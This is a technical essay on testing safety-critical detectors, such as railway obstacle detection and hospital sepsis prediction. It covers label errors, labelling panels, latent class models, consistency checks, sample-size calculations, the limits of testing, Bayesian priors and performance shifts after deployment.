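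Face recognition tests take their reference answers from official records of who is in each photo, so nobody has to judge whether two faces match. At strict thresholds, though, rare mistakes in the records matter. Suppose a test makes 10 million comparisons between supposedly different people, and the algorithm wrongly matches 10 pairs. If clerks had registered another 10 of the people under two names, the algorithm would correctly match those pairs, but the test would count them as false matches and the measured false match rate would double. NIST (2019) reported that it had to correct some identity labels in one of its own image sets.

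### Staged and synthetic cases

Testers can also stage cases themselves, so that they know the right answer before the test begins. For example, they can put a dummy on the track or send an impostor to an e-gate with someone else's passport. Staging is often the only practical way to get enough dangerous cases.

Software can similarly insert an object at a known position into recorded sensor data. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) does this with laser scans to test cars that share sensor data. The system should then find everything it found before, plus the new object. Testers need to allow some tolerance in the boxes the system draws around objects, because these shift slightly and requiring an exact match produces many false alarms.

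The method gives certainty only about what the testers added. A real person in the background of the recording may still be unlabelled. The inserted person can also be a bad test case, for instance if the software has hidden them completely behind a bush. Detectors may find dummies or pasted figures more easily than real people. Testers can check this by comparing miss rates on the staged cases and on a smaller set of real encounters that have good reference answers. If the rates clearly differ, the staged cases are still useful for finding faults, but their miss rate cannot be used as evidence for approval.

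### Panels that settle disagreements

Where no instrument can measure the correct answer, several people can judge each case, and the majority answer can serve as the reference. If three labellers are each right 95% of the time and err independently, the majority is right in 99.3% of cases. However, Volkov and colleagues write that majority votes reduce random errors but do not fix systematic bias. For example, if each labeller is still right 95% of the time but 3% of cases mislead everyone, and only the remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 3.1% of cases. Adding more labellers cannot bring this below 3%.

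Better information improves reference answers more than extra votes do. For example, the reading centre in the eye disease trial had better photographs and extra scans. The panel should also judge each case before it sees the system's answer, to avoid automation bias. Penquitt and colleagues found a similar bias in some of their image collections, where suggesting an answer made annotators more likely to choose it.

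The panel should check all the cases where the system and the labels disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree. The disagreements are few and seem to contain most of the label errors, but checking only them misses any errors the system and the labels share. In the invented example, a perfect panel that checked only the disagreements between the person and the labels would correct 250 wrong labels but miss the 250 cases where both made the same mistake. The person's score would rise to 97.5%, although their true accuracy is 95%. The score of a system that had learned from the same labellers would be inflated in the same way. In a random sample of the cases where the person and the labels agree, the panel would find about 26 errors in every 1,000.

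AI systems can serve on a panel. When GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators relabelling ImageNet on difficult cases, they accepted its answer about half the time. A panel of only AI models is much less convincing, because their errors coincide too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Choosing models from different developers may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that doing so lowered the correlation between two models' errors but had little consistent effect on how often both accepted the same false claim.

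With several human labels per case, a panel can sometimes supply evidence that a system is better than the panel's average member. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive two bounds for this:

- The labellers' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement, counting each labeller's agreement with themselves as 100%. This assumes that one labeller being right does not make another less likely to be right.
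- The system's accuracy is at least its agreement with the panel's vote. On a yes-or-no task, this assumes that the system is right more often than not when the vote is wrong.

If three independent labellers are each right 95% of the time, any two agree in 90.5% of cases, and the first bound is 96.8%. The system with 99% accuracy would agree with their majority vote in 98.3% of cases, which is above the bound, so it is better than the average labeller. The second assumption is the weak one, because a system trained on these people's labels may repeat the errors they share. The result also does not show whether the system is better than the best labeller or the panel as a whole.

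### Estimating accuracy without a perfect reference

Latent class models treat the right answer as unknown and estimate the accuracy of several imperfect raters from the pattern of agreement among them. A rater can be a person, a laboratory test or an AI component.

For example, suppose two detectors never raise false alarms, and each finds 800 people on a stretch of track, 640 of whom are the same people. Detector A found 640 of the 800 people whom B found, so if their misses are independent, A's sensitivity is 80%. The total number of people there can then be estimated at about 1,000 (800 / 0.8) without anyone counting them.

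This estimate is wrong when the detectors tend to miss the same people. Suppose again that 1,000 people were there and each detector finds 800, but fog hides 150 people from both, and 750 people are found by both. The same calculation gives a sensitivity of 94% instead of the true 80%, and a total of about 850 people, because it leaves out the people hidden by the fog.

Real raters also raise false alarms, which adds unknowns. If *p* is the share of real cases, the probability that both raters say yes is

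sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × *p* + (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂) × (1 − *p*)

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two raters are enough if both judge the same cases in two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the three conditions:

1. The share of real cases differs between the populations.
2. Each rater has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.
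3. Given the true answer, the raters' errors are independent.

Each population then gives three independent proportions, which makes six measurements for six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two values of *p*). This leaves no spare data to test whether the conditions hold. For AI components, the second and third conditions are doubtful. Day and night recordings are a poor choice of populations because a camera captures less detail at night. Pairing a dermatologist with a skin-cancer classifier trained on dermatologists' labels is also a poor choice, because both may miss the same melanomas.

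In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated studies with five tests for an infection. One test, a bacterial culture, found only 65% of infections. When the analysis treated the culture as perfect, it underestimated the other tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points, because when they detected infections that the culture had missed, it counted these as false alarms. Allowing for errors in the culture helped greatly, but assuming that the tests' errors were independent caused a new problem when the other tests shared errors. In one such scenario, the 95% intervals for the culture's specificity contained the true value only about 8% of the time.

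More complicated models can allow for shared errors, but their estimates depend on the model chosen. When Keddie and colleagues reanalysed data from 320 patients in Thailand, the culture's estimated sensitivity ranged from 60% to 74%, depending on which tests they allowed to share errors. That range is useful for a disease with no reliable test, but it is far too wide to show that a detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000.

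### Consistency checks

Testers can also find errors without knowing or estimating any right answer. They give the system two or more inputs whose right answers must be consistent with each other. If the system's answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of an object recogniser, which should find the same objects in a video played backwards as in the original.

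Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied consistency checks to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Nobody can say exactly how good a chess position is, but turning or mirroring the board doesn't change how good it is if there are no pawns and castling is not possible. In 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, the program's ratings of the original and altered boards differed by more than a quarter of its scale. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail but changed that decision when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

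For a yes-or-no task, testers can calculate a minimum error rate from the contradictions. Suppose they mirror 1,000 images from the train's camera, and in 30 pairs the detector warns for one version but not the other. Exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 30 of the 2,000 answers, or 1.5%, are wrong. If mirrored images are a fair test and the error limit is 1%, testers know, without labelling any images, that the detector has failed.

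A component that passes a consistency test may still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake every time. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of finance questions, such as reworded ones or ones with the options in a different order. About 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent across versions, and most of these were identical in every version. Similarly, a detector that never recognises a person lying down would pass the mirror test, because it would miss the person in both the original and the mirrored image.

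Developers can also remove the contradictions without removing the errors. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) found that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, with a strong correlation for some checks and little for others. But adjusting a forecaster's answers to satisfy particular checks did not make its forecasts more accurate. The checks are therefore more informative if the developer does not know them in advance. Failing them can justify rejecting a component, but approving one requires reference answers from another source.

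### What a test report should say about its reference answers

- Where the answers come from (biopsy, follow-up, instrument, staging or human judgement), with the number of cases for each.
- How many of the reference answers are probably wrong, separately for overlooked and wrongly marked cases, and how the testers estimated this. If the limit is 1 miss in 1,000 and 1 in 100 reference answers is wrong, a pass means little.
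- Which cases have no reference answer and why. The report should give the result twice, once with all of these counted as errors and once with all counted as correct.
- Who judged the cases, what information they had, whether they saw the system's output first, and whether the same people labelled its training data.
- How often the judges disagreed before any discussion, and who settled it.
- Which answers the testers changed after seeing the system's results, the score before and after, and whether they also rechecked cases where system and label agreed.
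- For a latent class model, which raters may share errors, and how far the result moves under other plausible assumptions.
- For consistency checks, the number of contradictions, whether the developer knew the checks beforehand, and the error rate among answers that passed, measured on a sample with reliable reference answers.

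## Designing the test and working out how much evidence is needed

Good reference answers let testers count the detector's misses correctly. The number and choice of encounters in the test determine what testers can conclude from that count. To show that it meets the limit of 1 miss in 1,000, derived earlier from the tolerable harm, the detector has to get through about 3,000 encounters without a miss.

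### The test plan

Testers should write a plan and date it before the first test run. It has to settle six things, in this order because the later ones depend on the earlier ones:

1. The metric, the required level and the statistical analysis.
2. The sampling unit, which is what counts as one case. For a train this is an encounter and for a cancer test a patient, rather than an image.
3. The operating conditions to cover, and the share of cases from each.
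4. The test data that the developer must not see, and who keeps them.
5. The number of cases.
6. The pass rule, for example "at most one miss in 4,750 encounters", and what happens to spoiled runs, such as one in which the dummy fell over.

Counting images instead of people makes a test look much larger than it is. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) discuss a collection of street videos with 182,326 labelled boxes around only 759 different pedestrians. The best of the four systems they list missed 24% of the boxes and largely lost track of 22% of the pedestrians. If its misses had been independent between images, it would have lost track of almost nobody, because each pedestrian appears in about 240 images on average.

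The mix of conditions in a test can matter as much as the number of cases. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a traffic-light detector tested in several countries. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity across all thresholds, was 0.85 on German recordings but only 0.51 on American ones, although the training data included data from both countries.

Testers may include difficult conditions more often than they occur in real operation, as long as they correct for this afterwards. Suppose 10% of real encounters happen at dusk, but the test has 1,500 encounters at dusk and 1,500 in daylight. The detector misses 6 people at dusk, a miss rate of 0.4%, and none in daylight. The raw miss rate across the whole test is 0.2%, but the estimate for real operation is 10% × 0.4% = 0.04%.

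Demonstrating a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 separately for each of six conditions would take about 18,000 encounters. A plan that needs fewer encounters could require at most 1 in 1,000 overall and 1 in 100 in each condition. Meeting the per-condition requirement takes 299 encounters in each condition without a miss.

### How many encounters it takes

If the detector's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The test should be long enough that a detector exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

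0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the upper 95% limit for the failure rate after *n* cases without a failure is about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. The rule also works for hours. To show that the detector raises at most one false alarm in 100 hours, testers need 300 hours without a false alarm.

A plan that allows a few misses needs more encounters, but good detectors are more likely to pass:

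| Misses allowed | Encounters | Chance of passing at a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000 | At 1 in 5,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | 98% | 99.9% |

A detector that misses half as often as the requirement allows fails the shortest test nearly four times out of five. A supplier who wants a 90% chance of passing needs a detector with a true miss rate of about 1 in 28,000.

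The testers have to choose a row of the table before they start. Suppose they plan for 3,000 encounters with no misses allowed, see one miss, and continue to 4,750 because that test allows one. A detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing either test on its own. Allowing the switch raises its chance of passing to about 7.6%, and each further extension raises it more.

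The numbers in the second column come from exact binomial intervals. The upper end of each interval is the miss rate at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only 5%. For 1 miss in 4,750, that rate is 0.1%. The textbook formula, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate, gives 0.056%, making the detector look almost twice as good. That formula works well when there are many misses, but it gives an interval of zero width when there are none.

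The pass rule should use the less favorable end of the interval instead of the observed rate. Under that rule, the eye-disease trial described earlier would have missed its sensitivity goal.

### Testing against a human reference

A superiority test has to show that the machine misses fewer people than drivers do, while a non-inferiority test has to show that it is not worse than drivers by more than a margin chosen beforehand.

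Suppose drivers miss 2% of people and the detector misses 1.5%. The following numbers give the test an 80% chance of succeeding (its "power") at 95% confidence:

| Type of test | Encounters for the detector | Encounters for drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority, if the drivers' 2% is known exactly | 3,700 | none |
| Superiority, with separate encounters for drivers | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Superiority, with the same encounters for both | 3,700 | the same 3,700 |
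| Non-inferiority with a margin of 0.5 percentage points, separate encounters | 2,100 | 2,100 |

Testing the driver and the detector on the same encounters helps because only the encounters that exactly one of them misses affect the comparison. The third row assumes that both miss the same 1% of people. The driver must not see the detector's warnings during such a test.

Showing non-inferiority takes fewer encounters because the margin allows the detector to miss somewhat more often than drivers do. With a driver miss rate of 2%, a margin of 0.5 percentage points allows up to 25% more misses, so whoever sets the margin has to justify that increase. Margins can also add up if each new version only has to be non-inferior to the last one, and four versions could double the miss rate from 2% to 4%. Every version should therefore be tested against the original driver miss rate.

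The human miss rate measured in a test is also uncertain. If drivers missed 20 of 1,000 people, the 95% interval for their true miss rate runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. A detector with a proven miss rate below 2% could therefore still be worse than these drivers.

For road deaths, the human figure comes from national statistics, which look more reliable. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a fixed benchmark, but explained why human rates are uncertain. One year's count is only an estimate of the underlying rate, and human driving keeps getting safer (the rate was 1.73 in 1994). Injury and crash rates are more uncertain still because many incidents go unreported (60% of crashes, by one estimate).

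### Where testing alone runs out

If a train encounters a person on the track once every 1,000 hours, collecting 3,000 encounters takes 3 million hours. Ten test trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would need 60 years. Verifying the failure rates that aviation demands would take much longer.

Two papers from 1993 set out the problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. If the system failed at exactly that rate, observing one failure would take 10¹⁰ hours on average, which is over a million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

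Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone with no prior opinion who sees a system run for *t* hours without failure can give only even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. Even odds of 10⁹ hours without failure therefore require 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing. They also point out that such strict targets are not absurd, because at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

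Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars, with 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour:

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Show a death rate no higher than the human one, if no deaths occur | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Estimate a death rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Show that a car with a 20% lower death rate is better than people (80% power) | 11 billion | 500 years |

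If the car is only 5% better, the last figure rises to 215 billion miles. The time required depends on the size of the fleet. With 10,000 cars, 275 million miles would take less than seven weeks, but a company with that many cars on public roads has effectively already deployed them. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would also have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

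The failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how quickly testers can try it out, so no single numerical limit applies to all systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the limits of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand that others had attributed to them. For the train, testing can feasibly demonstrate a rate of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters if someone arranges the encounters. Showing a collision rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour just by running trains would take 30 million hours without a collision.

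### What 392 km can show

Real railway trials are far smaller. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports on the European project whose train consistently stopped at least 15 m from obstacles. Between June and September 2025, the train completed 49 runs without anyone driving it, mostly between the Dutch cities of Hengelo and Enschede. It covered about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes. If a train encounters a person on the track once per 1,000 hours on average, the chance of even one encounter in that time is about 1%.

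The testers therefore put a mannequin on the track. They did at least ten runs with it, at 20 km/h in daylight and dry weather, and reported no missed obstacles. Ten runs without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%.

The project ran the trial to gain experience with the technology on a real railway, find out whether the subsystems worked together, and give their developers feedback. The trial was not meant to prove a miss rate. The project deliberately left out breakdowns and emergencies, and a safety driver was always on board. The driver had to intervene near obstacles early on, until engineers fixed problems with the collision avoidance system. An approval test would have to start counting again after the last such fix.

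A small trial can still show that a component is inadequate. The stereo camera reliably detected a person up to 50 m away, and by the project's calculation the train can stop within that distance from 34 km/h. From 80 km/h it needs 247 m. These results are enough to show, without staging 3,000 encounters, that this camera alone cannot protect people at 80 km/h.

### Staged encounters and simulation

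Staging removes most of the waiting. If each staged encounter takes ten minutes, 3,000 of them take 500 hours instead of 3 million. Butler and Finelli calculated that, for the 10⁻⁹ target and with a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives a single input a month. Staging therefore helps most when a function rarely has to act, though testers also need time to check each answer.

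The railway still has to measure the encounter rate separately, which it can do on ordinary trains with drivers. The staged encounters must also resemble real ones. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares testing cars in selected scenarios with testing them in ordinary driving, and finds that neither method is always better.

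Simulation is faster still, but it can replace real tests only to the extent that its results match reality. To check this, testers can recreate staged encounters in the simulator and compare the results case by case, because similar miss rates are not enough. If the detector misses 6 of 300 people on the track and 6 of the same 300 in the simulator, but only one person is missed in both, the simulator is producing misses for the wrong reasons.

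A simulator can agree with every real encounter used to check it and still fail to reproduce some of the detector's real misses. Suppose testers recreate 300 real encounters in the simulator and find no case where the detector missed a person in reality but detected them in simulation. By the rule of three, such cases could still make up as much as 1% of all real encounters. Even if the detector then missed no one in a million simulated encounters, its real miss rate could be 1%, ten times the limit. Lowering this bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 matched real encounters, which would be enough to test the detector against the limit without the simulator.

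Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and its method of checking answers then limit what the tests can show. Testers can still use the misses in simulation to decide which encounters to stage more often.

Importance sampling makes this systematic. Testers sample the dangerous cases more often and give each of them less weight. Suppose 1% of real encounters are with people in dark coats at dusk, and the detector misses 5% of them. A random sample of 3,000 encounters contains about 30 such people, and the detector misses one or two. If testers devote half the sample to them, they see about 75 misses in 1,500 encounters. Each miss counts for 1/50, because such people appear 50 times as often in the test as in reality. These misses therefore contribute 75 ÷ 50 ÷ 3,000 = 0.05% to the overall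 miss rate. A random sample gives the same answer on average, but it could easily contain no misses of this kind, or three.

The method's main weakness is that its weights may be wrong. If people in dark coats at dusk make up 3% of encounters instead of 1%, they contribute 0.15%, which alone exceeds the limit. The method also leaves fewer test cases for dangers nobody has thought of.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

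Testers usually know something about the likely miss rate before the test, such as how similar detectors performed or the results of earlier tests. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible miss rate before the test, and then update it with the test results. "95% confidence" then has a different meaning, namely that there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below the limit, given the evidence.

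People may have to specify a complete prior distribution when they can justify only a small part of it. When failures are rare, the parts they invented can determine the result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000". The calculation then uses the least favourable of all the prior distributions that fit this statement.

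If the test has no misses, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability on exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above the limit of 1 in 1,000. After *n* encounters, the confidence that the detector meets the limit is

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

| Prior confidence in at most 1 in 10,000 | Encounters without a miss for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
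| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Strong prior evidence thus reduces the 3,000 encounters by almost three quarters, while weak prior evidence doesn't reduce them at all. But a prior probability of 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous projects, and we start from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90%, a supplier would need to have used the method to build eight comparable detectors, all shown to miss at most 1 person in 10,000. Few suppliers will have such a record, and critics can still question whether the earlier detectors were similar enough.

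A single miss greatly increases the amount of testing needed under this method. Suppose the assessor also assumes that no detector can do better than 1 miss in 100,000. With 90% prior confidence and one miss, the test needs about 5,400 encounters, more than the 4,750 needed without any prior. In the least favourable case, a good detector would almost never miss anyone, so even one miss is strong evidence that this detector is bad.

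What the assessor knows about a failure can also affect how much further evidence is needed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor for a self-driving car that fails once during operation. If the assessor knows only that the monitor failed, a finite number of further successes restores the lost confidence. If the assessor has the same prior but also knows whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm, no number of successes is enough. This is because the prior has a lower limit only for both kinds of error together, so it allows for a good monitor that practically never makes the kind that occurred. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed would therefore be too optimistic without noticing. Separate lower limits for misses and false alarms solve the problem, provided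 there is evidence for them.

For extremely low failure rates, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must essentially believe in those odds before the test begins. The evidence for the prior therefore deserves more scrutiny than the test.

### How a test loses its value

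Reusing test data is probably the easiest mistake to make. Suppose a detector with a true miss rate of 0.4% misses 12 of 3,000 people. The developer studies the 12 cases and retrains the detector until it finds all of them. The detector now gets a perfect score on the same test, but if the retraining prevents only a quarter of misses in general, the true miss rate is still 0.3%, three times the 0.1% limit. The developer may learn from the 12 cases but needs to test the next version on new data.

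Even with new data for each attempt, repeated attempts raise the chance that a version passes by luck. If a supplier submits ten versions that are all exactly at the limit, and each faces 3,000 new encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter each time.

Choosing the best of several models has a similar effect. Suppose ten models each have a true miss rate of 0.2% and are tested on 1,000 encounters. Each has a 13.5% chance of missing nobody. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten misses nobody is 77%. The developer should choose a model with one set of encounters and test only that model on another. Alternatively, the developer can run the final test on all ten at 99.5% confidence instead of 95%, which raises the number of encounters required without a miss from 3,000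 to about 5,300.

Changing the detector during the test also invalidates the count because, as Bloomfield and colleagues stress, the evidence has to come from a single version of the software. Retraining changes how a model responds to all images, so the new version may find one more person but miss another whom the old version found. Repairs also improve reliability less and less over time. In data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

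Correlated test cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose 30 people each take part in 100 staged encounters. The equivalent number of independent cases is roughly *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the total number of encounters, *m* is the number per person and *r* is the correlation between misses of the same person. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 encounters are equivalent to about 275 independent cases. Even with a correlation of 0.01, they are equivalent to only about 1,500. Testing more people with fewer encounters each would provide more evidence from the same number of runs.

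Leakage means that test cases, or near copies of them, get into the training data. If 900 of the 3,000 encounters leaked, the detector will probably find those people however good or bad it is. The other 2,100 support a limit of only 1 in 700. Leaks are easy to overlook when developers split their images at random, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart can end up one in the training set and the other in the test set. Braakman and colleagues took both their 8,835 training images and their 600 validation images from the project's own test recordings. That is reasonable during development, but testers should keep whole days, places and people out of the training data when the test is for approval.

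## Why test results differ from results in use

A detector can pass a well-designed test and still perform worse once a railway or a hospital uses it. The test estimates performance for the cases, equipment and users it included, and some of these usually change when the detector goes into service. The best-documented examples come from hospitals, where researchers can compare a model's output with what later happened to each patient.

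### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, an American maker of electronic patient records, built a model that calculates a patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

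In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them. It raised alarms in 6,971 stays, and 12% of those alarms were correct. Only 183 of the correct alarms were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

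Part of the gap came from the reference answers, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers call imprecise in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Timing also mattered because the original model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by prescribing them. In a later study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before any treatment or tests.

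Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It beat the first version at all four, but the results still varied widely:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
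|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score above which it finds 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the scores in that situation. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

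### When real cases become rarer

MetroHealth has the best area under the curve in the table and the fewest false alarms per healthy patient, but its precision is lower than Oregon's. Sepsis prevalence at MetroHealth was less than a third of Oregon's, so a smaller share of its alarms were for real cases.

Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a test of 10,000 cases, half of them positive, it finds 4,750 of the 5,000 positives and wrongly flags 250 of the 5,000 negatives, so 95% of its alarms are right. If only 1% of 10,000 cases in use are positive, it finds 95 of the 100 positives and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 negatives, so 95 of its 590 alarms are right, or about 16%.

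| Share of positive cases | Correct alarms per 10,000 cases | False alarms per 10,000 cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |

The detector is the same in every row. Developers often test on sets with many positive cases because rare ones are expensive to collect. This does no harm as long as nobody expects the same precision in use. A hospital can calculate the precision beforehand from the sensitivity, the specificity and its own prevalence. If it wants half the alarms to be right at a prevalence of 1%, it needs a specificity of about 99%. It could also run the detector only on patients a doctor has already referred, because the disease is more common among them.

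The calculation optimistically assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Where a disease is rarer, its cases are often milder, and a detector trained on advanced tumours may miss small ones.

### Different places, hidden groups and later years

New equipment and new kinds of patients can shift a model's scores. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, although both hospitals had tuned the same product on their own data. Comparing the distribution of scores at a new site with the distribution in the test reveals such a shift. The remedy is to choose a threshold for the new site and test the model there. In a British study of stored mammograms, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the AI developer first set the threshold using 10,000 cases from each of the two screening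 centres, and said it would do the same before any use in practice.

Average accuracy can also change when the mix of patients changes. Wong and colleagues think the sepsis model is better at detecting infections that patients have on arrival than those that develop on the ward. Suppose it finds 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second (invented figures). Its sensitivity would be 78% at a hospital where 80% of cases are of the first kind, but 54% at a specialist centre where only 40% are. A buyer could calculate this difference from the two separate figures, but not from the 78% alone. Problems in small groups are harder to detect. If a group makes up 1% of a test, even complete failure on it barely changes the average, so testers have to look for such groups deliberately.

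Drift is a change over time at the same site. Doctors change how they treat patients, laboratories replace their machines, and a camera lens on a train gets scratched. The first sepsis model was trained on records that were three to six years old when the Michigan researchers tested it, though nobody has worked out how much of the gap was due to age. Slow drift is easy to overlook. If a miss rate grows by 2% a month, it doubles in about three years, so a detector that started at half its permitted miss rate would reach the limit in that time. One warning sign is that the alarm rate changes while the prevalence stays constant.

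Testing on the most recent data reduces the problem, but good reference answers can take years to obtain. The British study used mammograms from 2016 to allow three years of follow-up without disruption from the pandemic. Its reference answers are therefore unusually reliable, but the images are now ten years old.

### A metric that doesn't fit the decision

The usual evaluation of the sepsis model takes only each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, so one high score in a week can count as a success. But a nurse has to decide whether to act on the current score, and the model produced a median of 93 scores per patient at Michigan. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version by patient and by individual score on 31,951 hospital stays. Performance was lower by individual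 score, with an area under the curve of 0.62 instead of 0.86 and precision of 4% instead of 14.5%.

Both results are correct. The first matters to a hospital that wants a watchlist of patients for the whole stay, and the second to one that wants staff to go to the bedside at each alarm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues trace such mismatches to a habit in machine learning of comparing models with one another, when a hospital needs to know whether a model is good enough for a particular job. To avoid this, testers can write down who will act on an output, and when, before they choose the metric.

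### When people change what they do

Once staff see a model's alarms, their responses can change the data later used as reference answers. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if organs were failing and doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics. Suppose 200 of 1,000 flagged patients have sepsis, and the alarms lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for another 100 whose organs are failing for some other reason. All 300 then count as having sepsis, so the measured precision is 30% instead of 20%. Alarms can also make precision look too low, because early antibiotics may prevent the organ failure, and the correct alarm is then counted as false.

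Sepsis rates at the four health systems did not rise after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. This is only moderately reassuring, because the old version was already raising alarms during the years used for comparison.

In other systems, people also supply the input. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

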